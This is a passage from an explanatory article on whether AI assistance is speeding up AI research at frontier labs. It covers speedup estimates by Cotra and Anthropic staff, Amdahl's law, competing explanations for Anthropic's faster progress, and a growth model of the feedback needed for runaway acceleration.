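| 1.1 times | 1.15 to 1.2 times | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 2.9 times | 3.9 to 4.8 times | 15 to 23 times |

Cotra gave a range of 4 to 9 times for a doubled pace, allowing for uncertainty in the first step. She then raised the estimate to about 10, because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times. By Amdahl's law, that would be possible only if at most 8% of their original work still took as long as before.

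Even the smallest speedup in the last column, 1.3, is about 300 times the effect of the 2% faster compiler on research. This difference is the main reason to doubt that compilers' failure to take off is much evidence about AI. An AI system can do some of researchers' thinking and experimenting, rather than just saving them a little waiting as a compiler does.

#### Disagreement over the cause

The doubling at Anthropic may have had little to do with AI's help. In a post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's pace of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. AI agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025, but progress at the frontier as a whole didn't double a second time, so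 Anthropic may simply have received the same benefit later.

This is a serious alternative because the two changes are similar in size. METR's estimate is consistent with it, since the team thought factors other than AI had played a larger role in late 2025. The disagreement is mostly about why the faster pace continued, and Anthropic redacted the evidence on that point.

Opinions about the future differ even more. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) calculated in September that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In the growth model, that would put r × *f* at about 0.1 to 0.2. Naam also argued that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, but he wrote this before METR published its assessment and OpenAI published its loss data.

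Cotra concluded that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), one of METR's central findings was that it observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

Under Cotra's assumptions about labor and experiments, a bottleneck could double the value of r needed for progress to accelerate. If AI labor grows in proportion to A but the number of experiments a company can run stays the same, labor provides only half the feedback, so *f* is 0.5 and r has to be above 2. If better training methods also let the company run proportionally more experiments, *f* and the threshold both return to 1. Better methods do allow more experiments on small models, but researchers may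 still need to test some ideas on the largest models, whose training runs have been growing.

Results over the next year or two could help show why Anthropic's progress sped up. If AI's help is the cause, progress should keep accelerating as the company's models get better at research, unless returns diminish too quickly. If the company was only catching up on reasoning models, its progress should stay close to the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024.
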